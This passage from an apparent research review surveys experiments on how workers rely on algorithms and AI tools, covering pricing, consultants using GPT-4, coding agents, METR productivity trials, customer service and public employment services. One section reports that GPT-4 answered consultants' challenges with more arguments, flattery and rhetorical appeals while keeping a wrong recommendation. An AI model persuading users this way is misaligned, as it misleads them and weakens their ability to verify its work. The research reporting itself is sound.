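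In one version of the experiment, workers predicted how well new products would sell, and the algorithm used their predictions as its starting estimates. Workers then followed its advice slightly more. The best performers had been more likely than others to ignore the algorithm, but they were also more likely to follow it once it included their forecasts.

One possible reason is that the workers' knowledge improved the recommendations. Another is that the recommendations moved closer to what workers already wanted to do. Workers may also have felt more in control. The change had more effect on workers to whom the company delegated more decisions, which fits this last explanation, but that comparison was not randomized. Asking every worker for a forecast but using only some of the forecasts would help separate these explanations.

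Whatever the reason, it makes sense to use a worker's opinion as a starting estimate. The opinion has the most influence when there are few sales to learn from, which is also when the car-parts merchants had the most to contribute. As sales come in, the data gradually outweigh it, so a poor guess does limited damage, whereas an ordinary override isn't automatically corrected in this way.

### Being watched

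People may also override an AI because of how following its advice would look to others. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job platform, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, the freelancers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

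The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be offered the same job again for $20. A human-resources specialist's scores influenced who got the offer. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again.

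| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Being watched did not make workers choose more carefully when to trust the AI. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate. Their accuracy stayed the same when they switched and fell when they did not. In the private group's data, Almog also reversed 14% of the switches at random. This cut the average gain from the AI's advice from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3, so the extra overrides were about as good as random ones.

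A worker who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time, so even the private group relied on the AI too little. Workers who were being watched relied on it even less. If the AI had been less accurate, the same reluctance could have improved results, but only by luck, since workers were not getting better at spotting its errors.

Almog's model shows how reputation can produce this. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. If the evaluator marks them down for using the AI, they should switch only when

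confidence in own answer ≤ AI's accuracy − λ,

where λ is the penalty for relying on the AI a little more, measured in units of accuracy. Between the two thresholds, switching would make the answer more likely to be right but would lower the worker's score. The model also works in reverse. An employer who rewarded people for following the AI would make λ negative, and workers would accept advice even when they had good reason to think their own answer was better.

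The workers' fear of a penalty was realistic, at least when other workers did the judging. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score other workers' profiles and paid them partly based on how accurate the person they were matched with turned out to be. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected a penalty of that size for using an AI that was 85% accurate would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since a person who reaches the same accuracy with less help may be more skilled, although the job on offer came with the same AI help.

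Workers seem to have been most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback on the platform. Confidence in their own judgement was the choice of 25.8% of workers who expected the feedback to mention how much they used the AI, compared with 11.9% when it would not. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference to how much they used the AI.

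The images came from a research dataset, so nobody depended on the answers, though the chance of further work was real. The concern is familiar in other jobs and resembles caseworkers' fear of blame. It also makes any override record harder to interpret, because people who know their overrides are being counted may override to make an impression.

### Bypassing judgement or calibrating it

Zalando's managers did not know about the first experiment, so they learned nothing from it, and Alibaba's packers only received easier instructions. One could fairly object that such companies improve their results by working around people's judgement, without changing how well calibrated those people's trust in the algorithm is.

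That is true of the individual workers. A company, however, can bring its final decisions closer to appropriate reliance by choosing which overrides to allow. Imdahl describes a related method for ordering supplies, in which planners see only the orders they are likely to improve. Suppose a model estimates the probability q that a planner will improve an order. An improvement is worth v, a failure to improve the order costs s, and the planner's time costs c. Showing the order to the planner is worthwhile when

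q × v − (1 − q) × s − c ≥ 0, which means q ≥ (s + c) / (v + s).

If, for example, an improvement is worth $100, a failure costs $1 and the planner's time costs $2, the planner should see every order with at least a 3% chance of improvement. In the study Imdahl presents, this approach automated more than 70% of orders and directed planners' attention to the cases where it was most useful. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the remaining orders, but only 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

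A filter of this kind also depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Zalando ranked managers' changes with forecasts from its own software, so an informative override may get a low ranking if the manager foresees a trend that the software has missed. If demand shifts suddenly, the prices and the filter could both be wrong at once, and the company would block corrections when it most needed them.

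Enforcing the algorithm's decisions carries the same risk, with no ranking to guide it. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes managers who override, disable or dodge software that rechecks staffing every few minutes. Amazon plans stricter enforcement, which would raise adherence whether the managers are protecting their authority or correcting the software's bad staffing decisions.

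Calibrating the managers themselves would require giving them feedback on their overrides. Zalando's random blocking showed which kinds of price change made money, so the company could show managers those results and then test whether their next changes were better. Neither experiment did this.

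## Experiments with professionals using generative AI

Generative AI produces text or code, which is harder to judge than a recommended price or box size. A draft report may contain a hundred statements, and a worker can keep some, rewrite others and delete the rest. Adherence has no obvious meaning here because there is no single recommendation to accept or override. The closest measure of over-reliance is the share of the AI's errors that remain in the finished work. For under-reliance, it is the share of correct material that the worker needlessly removes or rewrites, which researchers rarely measure.

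A wrong figure in a fluent paragraph also reads as well as a right one, so workers usually have to check a source to find it. Checking a statement is worth the effort when

e × d × h > c,

where e is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, h is the harm the error would do, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a report has 100 statements, five of them wrong, and each takes three minutes to check. Finding all five errors takes five hours, which may be more time than the AI saved. A worker who checks nothing may be making a reasonable bet.

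A worker can also go wrong at several points between reading an error and acting on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate reliance from skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). People may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification.

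### Consultants and a misleading case

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus introductory videos and documents on prompt engineering. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model. Models have improved so much since then that the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the largest tests of how professionals cope with a tool that fails without warning.

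About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Graders scored their work about 30% higher with GPT-4 than without it, and 34% higher with GPT-4 and the overview. The other 373 consultants studied a fictional company and recommended the brand they thought had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion if a user only gave it the instructions and materials.

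| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it. The group that also received the overview did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level, so the overview may have had no effect. On the shoe task, by contrast, consultants with the overview did slightly but significantly better than those with GPT-4 alone. Both results would make sense if the overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4, and so to rely on it more, without helping them judge when it was right.

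The experiment measured consultants' final answers, so it gives only a rough estimate of over-reliance. If GPT-4 gave every consultant the wrong brand, over-reliance was at most 29% among those with GPT-4 alone and 40% among those who also had the overview. Some of those consultants would have chosen wrongly anyway, as 15.5% did without AI. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, but the others' mistakes were harder to catch, because graders who did not know the right answer found AI-assisted advice more coherent even when it was wrong.

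BCG professionals helped design the tasks to resemble their usual work, and good performance could affect a consultant's bonus. But there was no client, and the researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it. The results therefore do not show how often consultants face such cases in practice.

Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's advice by questioning GPT-4. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a follow-up study of 72 of them, based on logs of 4,339 prompts. When they questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and arguments in its favour. When they challenged it again, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If they persisted, the replies used a still wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and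 rapport.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Thomas Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. The same number had GPT-4 in the brand task, so the 72 were probably those who challenged its output, about 30% of the total.

The logs show how GPT-4's replies changed, but to measure how much those changes persuaded anyone, researchers would have to randomly give some consultants a model that answered challenges neutrally. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. That doubt would also apply to the accuracy figures in the original experiment, although 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand.

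Even so, asking a model to justify its own answer is a weak way to verify it, because the reply may repeat the original mistake in more detail. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticize the output.

### Marking doubtful passages

A tool that marks suspicious statements could reduce the time workers spend checking. In the hypothetical report with five errors, suppose the tool marked ten statements, four of them wrong. Checking only the marked statements would take 30 minutes instead of five hours, but the fifth error would remain in an unmarked passage, which the worker might now trust more.

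Researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested such marking on Accenture's business research staff. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the results, and *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that there were 140 participants. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts used to produce it, and could use as much or as little of the text as they liked.

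The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the text. One had no highlighting. Another marked possible errors in orange and listed in blue any information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The "full friction" version added purple highlighting for terms that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably correct.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Full highlighting |
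|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

Participants without highlighting also missed 31% more errors in the first summary, and 10% more in the second, than those with it. These figures are relative and don't give the share of errors that either group caught. Even with highlighting, participants missed about half of the omissions, although the tool listed them below the text.

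Marking the probably correct passages took up readers' time without any visible benefit. This resembles the laboratory finding, described earlier, that people did worse with constant information than with a cue that appeared only when they were relying on the AI too much or too little.

People helped produce the highlighting, so it was better than a company could expect from an automatic tool, which would miss some errors and flag some correct statements. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* does not report separate detection rates for highlighted and unhighlighted errors. It also does not report how often participants removed correct statements, so it is unclear whether highlighting made them better at spotting errors or just more willing to delete highlighted text.

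Highlighting had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted such models or wanted to use them. The groups also gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. Beth Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* quotes the MIT researcher Gosline, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. But the tool may have found the errors for participants and taught them little, in which case their answers were accurate. Testing them afterwards on text without highlighting would distinguish between the two explanations.

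Participants did a familiar kind of task, with access to their usual sources and days to finish. This was closer to office work than a timed exercise would be, although they worked with supplied text and a hypothetical tool. They also stuck closely to what they were given, and their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text.

General warnings are easier to add than highlighting but seem to do less. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the message that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. Citations had more reliable effects, probably because they make checking easier.

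Describing where a system tends to fail also improved error checking and appropriate reliance in an experiment covering three kinds of task. BCG's overview instead taught consultants how to use GPT-4 effectively. Telling them that GPT-4 often overlooked qualifications buried in interview notes might have helped more. Blanchard and colleagues caution that studies in real settings remain rare, so the ranking of these methods comes mostly from simulated tasks.

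### Handing over a whole task

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, such as writing, running and correcting code. Their users may see only the finished product, and to check it they must understand choices the agent made. Logs of how people supervise agents record what users did, but usually not how much they knew about the task.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company think aloud as they worked. Each had 30 minutes to use the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists.

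The data did not record who had left, a fact included in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute. Agents working from the instructions alone did this badly, making a mistake that data scientists call label leakage. Suppose an agent labels everyone with few meetings and short working hours a "leaver", then trains a model to predict leavers from those same two variables. The model will look very accurate because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but it will have learned nothing about who actually leaves.

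Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. Only two participants, both experienced in data science, realized that their model was circular. On a test of how well participants understood what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents without looking at the intermediate steps, then ran out of time to review the result.

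Participants who understood their work submitted tasks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for those with low understanding. Two designers could explain none of the complete work they submitted, and one data scientist who understood everything finished an eighth of the task. The time limit probably exaggerated this difference, because the original hiring test allowed several days, though without AI.

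Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more and were more willing to delegate to it were later more confident in the output (a correlation of 0.68). Their work was no more complete or valid, which is a sign of poorly calibrated trust. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they delegated.

These correlations are uncertain because they come from 20 volunteers at one company, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies. The problem was realistic, but nobody's job depended on the model, and thinking aloud may have made participants more careful than usual.

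### Time savings that developers felt but did not get

People decide when to use AI partly by how much they think it helped last time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' impressions of how much AI helped with measured task times. In their trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in established software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

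Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The trial shows that experienced people can use a tool for months and still misjudge whether it helps. Their own experience would not have corrected the mistake, because they could not know how long the same task would have taken without AI. However, time spent does not measure appropriate reliance, since developers could work slowly because they were carefully rejecting bad code.

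METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In this trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on time, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than estimated.

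Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have barred them from using it for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

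Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only the six tasks that do not benefit, the trial would show no saving. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent on tasks, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

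METR is considering several other designs, each with its own drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the work would no longer be their own. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect an effect.

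In the meantime, METR has tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. A comparison of these estimates with the time staff spent suggests that they worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. These figures depend on the model's estimates and cover only tasks for which staff chose to use Claude Code.

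METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The answers can differ because AI leads people to take on different tasks. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but would never have spent a week on it. Such surveys still depend on self-assessment, which was very inaccurate in the first trial.

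METR's two trials resembled ordinary work because developers chose real tasks from their own projects. The condition that barred AI was realistic in early 2025 but had become artificial by the end of that year.

### Access and use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a four-week field experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service workers who had been in the job for less than a year. The company randomly gave 2,895 of them access to an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

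They used suggestions in only 21.5% of chats, mostly without editing them. About 18% of agents with access never used the assistant, while 6% used it in every chat. A comparison of users with non-users would be misleading, because agents with lower customer ratings and less experience used it more. Ni and colleagues instead compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, which gives the effect of access. They then estimated the effect of use:

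effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use due to access.

Access to the tool raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised the usage rate in the ratings data by 0.228. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated effect of 0.184 points for going from no use to use in every chat. This assumes that access makes no difference to agents who ignore the tool. In support of that assumption, Ni and colleagues found no significant change among agents who had access but never used it.

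| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1–5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No effect | No effect |

Customers were happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change which solutions company rules allowed. A company that looked only at ratings would have overestimated what the assistant achieved.

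The effect also varied widely between agents. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also returned slightly more often with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted how these agents worked, because those who used it spent longer in other chats before replying.

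Regression to the mean may have inflated these differences. Among agents with access to the assistant, the average rating in the lowest fifth rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect. If the assistant caused the whole rise, similar agents without it hardly improved, which would be surprising because regression to the mean should have raised their ratings anyway. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the decline in the top fifth.

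The experiment offers one rough measure of calibration. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem the AI identified matched the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents in the lowest fifth used 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of those that did not match. In the top fifth, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. If a match means the AI was right, both groups used right suggestions only about three to four percentage points more often than wrong ones.

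This was ordinary work with real customers, so it is the strongest field evidence among these experiments, but the agent's record is not an independent ground truth. An agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may also record it as the category, which makes the suggestion look correct. If that happened, agents were even worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones than the results show.

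## Randomized trials in public services

Public agencies often have too few staff to help everyone who needs it, so some use algorithms to predict who is most at risk. An official sees the prediction and decides what to do. In two trials in employment services and one in child protection, researchers randomly varied whether officials saw a prediction, or an explanation of it, then tracked what happened to the people concerned. Experiments in pretrial courts and college admissions, covered later, used similar designs.

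Employment and hospital records are a more independent ground truth for these researchers than the notes of Alibaba's customer service agents, but they are still imperfect because help from a caseworker or clinician can change the outcome. If an algorithm predicts that a man will be out of work for a year and a caseworker finds him a job within a month, the prediction looks wrong even if it was reasonable when the caseworker read it.

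### Explanations that clash with counsellors' beliefs

Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union have to judge how likely each newly registered person is to become long-term unemployed, meaning involuntarily out of work for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) tested whether explaining an algorithm's predictions improved these judgements. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and then stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The 79 counsellors in three randomly chosen centres also saw an explanation, while the 77 in the other three did not. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

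The explanations came from SHAP, a popular method that calculates how much each feature, or input fact, moved a prediction away from the model's average prediction. It averages each feature's effect over all the combinations of other features that could already be included. The method comes from game theory, where it is a way of splitting a team's winnings according to what each player contributed.

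Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%. Adding only a person's age raises it to 40%, adding only their education raises it to 35%, and adding both raises it to 50%. Age therefore contributes 10 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, an average of 12.5. Education contributes 5 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the full 20-point rise. The employment service's model had 95 features, and counsellors saw the six that mattered most, which for a high rating were the six that had raised the risk most.

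These lists are easy to misread. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that SHAP describes the model and not the labour market. If "college education" appears as a reason for high risk, it means only that this feature raised the model's prediction, but a counsellor may conclude that going to college makes people harder to employ. SHAP also divides importance among closely related features, so an important one can rank lower if the model includes several others like it.

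The algorithm and the counsellors disagreed about college-educated people. The algorithm tended to rate them as higher risk, while counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower their ratings. The researchers inferred from these overrides that the counsellors associated college education with lower risk, but did not ask them about it.

Wan and colleagues examined 5,728 cases that the algorithm had rated high-risk. Final assessments were about 14 percentage points less accurate in the centres with explanations than in those without when college education was among the six main features, and 3.5 points less accurate when it was not. The 10.4-point difference is the estimated loss of accuracy from displaying college education, the feature that clashed with counsellors' beliefs.

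Most of the harm occurred when counsellors changed the rating. Without explanations, changed ratings were about 43 points less accurate than unchanged ones in ordinary cases, but only 16 points less accurate in cases where college education was a main feature. Counsellors' doubts about college-educated people may have been better founded than their other doubts. With explanations, the gap in the college-education cases grew to 28 points. Counsellors chose which ratings to change, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between the cases.

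Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one feature that looked wrong and away from everything else they might have considered. The loan evaluators described earlier also paid attention to factors that looked odd, but their overrides improved. They may have been responding to contradictions within a particular application, whereas the job counsellors seem to have applied a general belief about education. That belief could be true of most people but unreliable for those the algorithm had rated high-risk.

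Explanations also affected confidence. In the 2022 analysis, counsellors who saw explanations were about 0.14 points more confident when at least four of the six displayed features were ones counsellors tended to rely on than when none were. Counsellors who saw no explanations were about 0.14 points less confident in the same kind of case, so the estimated effect of displaying matching features was 0.28 points. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what people already believe. If predictions with matching features were no more accurate than others, the extra confidence was poorly calibrated, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

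The evidence for harm is weaker than the 10-point estimate suggests. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) published the first analysis of the same trial in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* and found that explanations had a negligible effect on overall decision quality. The harm appeared when researchers looked at a subset of cases and at a feature they had identified from the trial's own data. They measured accuracy, not just adherence, but the result does not show whether counsellors rejected more right predictions, accepted more wrong ones, or both.

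There were also only three centres in each group. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even the most extreme result, in which the three centres with explanations did worst, would occur by chance one time in 20. The published margins of error are much narrower than this would suggest, apparently because the analysis treats thousands of cases as independent, even though counsellors in the same centre share managers, habits and a local labour market.

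Comparing cases with and without the college feature removes differences between centres that affect all cases equally, but not differences specific to college-educated people. The pandemic began during the trial and may have hit jobs for college-educated people harder around some centres than others. Technical limitations had prevented the researchers from randomizing individual counsellors.

The counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not find out whether their beliefs about college-educated people were right. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors why the model associates a feature with higher risk and showing them where they and the algorithm have each been wrong, but the trial did not test either idea.

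### Predictions and effort in Fribourg

Employment services usually predict who will struggle to find work so that caseworkers can help those people early. In a trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers who received such predictions instead gave more attention to people predicted to find work quickly. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the trial, which covered 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers.

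After the first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and forecast how many days the person would be unemployed. For a random half of each caseworker's cases, the computer then showed the algorithm's prediction. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), the prediction appeared next to the caseworker's own forecast. The display also included a "job chances barometer" and said whether the risk of long unemployment was low, average or high.

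Caseworkers disliked the extra work of the questionnaire, which they found slow and repetitive. Most refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory.

The algorithm performed badly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' forecasts. Both were too optimistic, the caseworkers by 82 days on average and the algorithm by 65. Arni and Körtner note that about 60% of the algorithm's predictions would have moved the caseworker's forecast in the right direction, but this is not strong evidence that the predictions were informative. If a caseworker forecasts 20 days, almost any other number will be higher, and most people will also be unemployed for longer than 20 days.

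How far should a caseworker have moved towards such a prediction? Arni and Körtner describe the revised forecast as a weighted average:

revised forecast = λ × own forecast + (1 − λ) × prediction.

The weight λ on the caseworker's own forecast should be close to 1 when that forecast is much more reliable than the algorithm's. With λ = 0.9, for example, a caseworker who forecast 200 days and saw a prediction of 80 would revise the forecast to 188. Caseworkers with well-calibrated trust in this algorithm would have changed their forecasts very little, but nobody could tell them how reliable the algorithm was in use.

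Caseworkers who saw the algorithm's prediction changed their forecasts only a little. Caseworkers made a second forecast about three months later in 1,174 cases. When the algorithm had predicted 90 days or less, second forecasts fell by about 24 days more if caseworkers had seen the prediction than if they had not. When it had predicted more than 180 days, seeing the prediction raised second forecasts by only about three days. These estimates are imprecise, and by then caseworkers had also learned a lot from watching the job search.

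Arni and Körtner looked for changes in four things caseworkers control: places on training and employment programmes, the number of applications they require, sanctions, and whether they hold a second meeting within 30 days. Only second meetings changed clearly. When the prediction was 90 days or less, showing it raised the share of people who had a second meeting by about 6 percentage points. For longer predictions, showing it made almost no difference. This was the opposite of both the trial's aim and official guidelines, which called for fewer meetings with highly employable people.

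Among people with short predictions, showing the prediction also raised the share who had left unemployment for a job within three months by about 7 percentage points. Their later earnings did not fall, and they were no more likely to register as unemployed again. The extra meetings may have caused the faster exits, but the trial cannot confirm this because it randomized whether predictions were shown, not who had extra meetings.

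Among people whose predictions caseworkers did not see, those with short predictions were only about 4 percentage points more likely to find work within a year than those with medium ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The caseworkers' own forecasts distinguished much better between people who would and would not find work. The algorithm therefore directed effort using a label that did little to identify the easy cases.

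### Avoiding blame and other explanations

Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Supervisors in the Swiss system monitor how quickly people return to work and discuss the results with caseworkers. A caseworker whose client stays unemployed for eight months can say that the case was difficult, but that excuse is less convincing if the algorithm predicted two months.

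In the model, supervisors expect a case to end within κ × p days, where p is the algorithm's prediction and κ is how much leeway they allow. The caseworker expects the case to last b days without extra effort, and effort e shortens it by that fraction. To meet the supervisor's expectation, the caseworker needs at least

e = 1 − κp / b.

Suppose κ is 1 and the caseworker expects the case to last 100 days. A prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort. A prediction of 80 days means shortening the case by 20%, and one of 60 days means shortening it by 40%, so a more optimistic prediction creates more pressure for the same client.

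A second version of the model allows for luck, so effort reduces the risk of blame without eliminating it. Effort helps most when the outcome is close to the supervisor's limit. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the caseworker expects 300, the case will probably exceed the limit whatever the caseworker does, so extra effort offers little protection. Arni and Körtner therefore expect the largest response when the prediction is short and the caseworker also thinks the client will find work soon.

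Their estimates imply the following changes in the chance of a second meeting within 30 days when caseworkers saw the prediction, in percentage points:

| Caseworker's own forecast | Prediction up to 90 days | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

The largest increase occurs where the model predicts it, but the model fits the rest of the table less well. When the caseworker and the algorithm agree, b equals p, so the required effort is 1 − κ regardless of the spell length they agree on. The formula alone does not explain why agreement on a short spell led to more meetings while agreement on a medium-length spell led to fewer.

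The main rival explanation is cream-skimming, in which caseworkers concentrate on easy clients because success with them is more likely or counts for more. A preference for motivated, cooperative clients would have a similar effect. Caseworkers have their own views about who is easy to help, so both patterns should also appear when they see no prediction. But when they saw no prediction, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This is good evidence against cream-skimming as a general habit.

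Other explanations involve the algorithm itself. Albright argues that following an algorithm's recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a recommendation makes people reluctant to choose anything else. Neither account fits Fribourg well, because the algorithm there predicted how long someone would be unemployed without recommending what to do about it. An optimistic prediction can expose an official to blame rather than protect them from it.

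However, Arni and Körtner did not measure fear of blame. Their model assumes that supervisors look at the predictions when they judge caseworkers, but only 23% of Swiss caseworkers had written performance targets. Caseworkers might also have taken a short prediction as a sign that one more meeting would be enough to get someone into work. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know which clients caseworkers thought would benefit most from help. They built the model to explain the results after seeing them, and the trial was registered only in June 2026. An agency could test the theory directly by randomly varying whether supervisors can see the predictions.

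It is also debatable whether help should go to the people at greatest risk. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a study of Sweden's employment service, centres on the trade-off between helping those in greatest need and helping those for whom a programme would make the most difference. An algorithm could predict unemployment perfectly and still send people to programmes that do little for them. Fribourg's caseworkers departed from the policy's aim, but their extra meetings may have done some good.

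### Fewer injuries without following the score

The same distinction between risk and benefit may explain why a child protection tool in Colorado worked even though staff did not follow its scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 children from 2,832 reports to one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they chose about 30%.

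Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a random half of households. The score reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, which ranged from less than 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The model had an AUC of 0.76, which means that 76% of the time it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home than to a randomly chosen child who was not.

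The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not account for the current allegation. Social workers knew this, and their training included examples of why it mattered. State law requires an investigation if a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even though a child with no history might score low. A child with a long history might also score high when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

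Households that were reported again kept their original assignment, so the control group stayed without scores for the whole trial. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Because the tool made no recommendation that teams could accept or override, this figure measures how often they looked at the score, not adherence.

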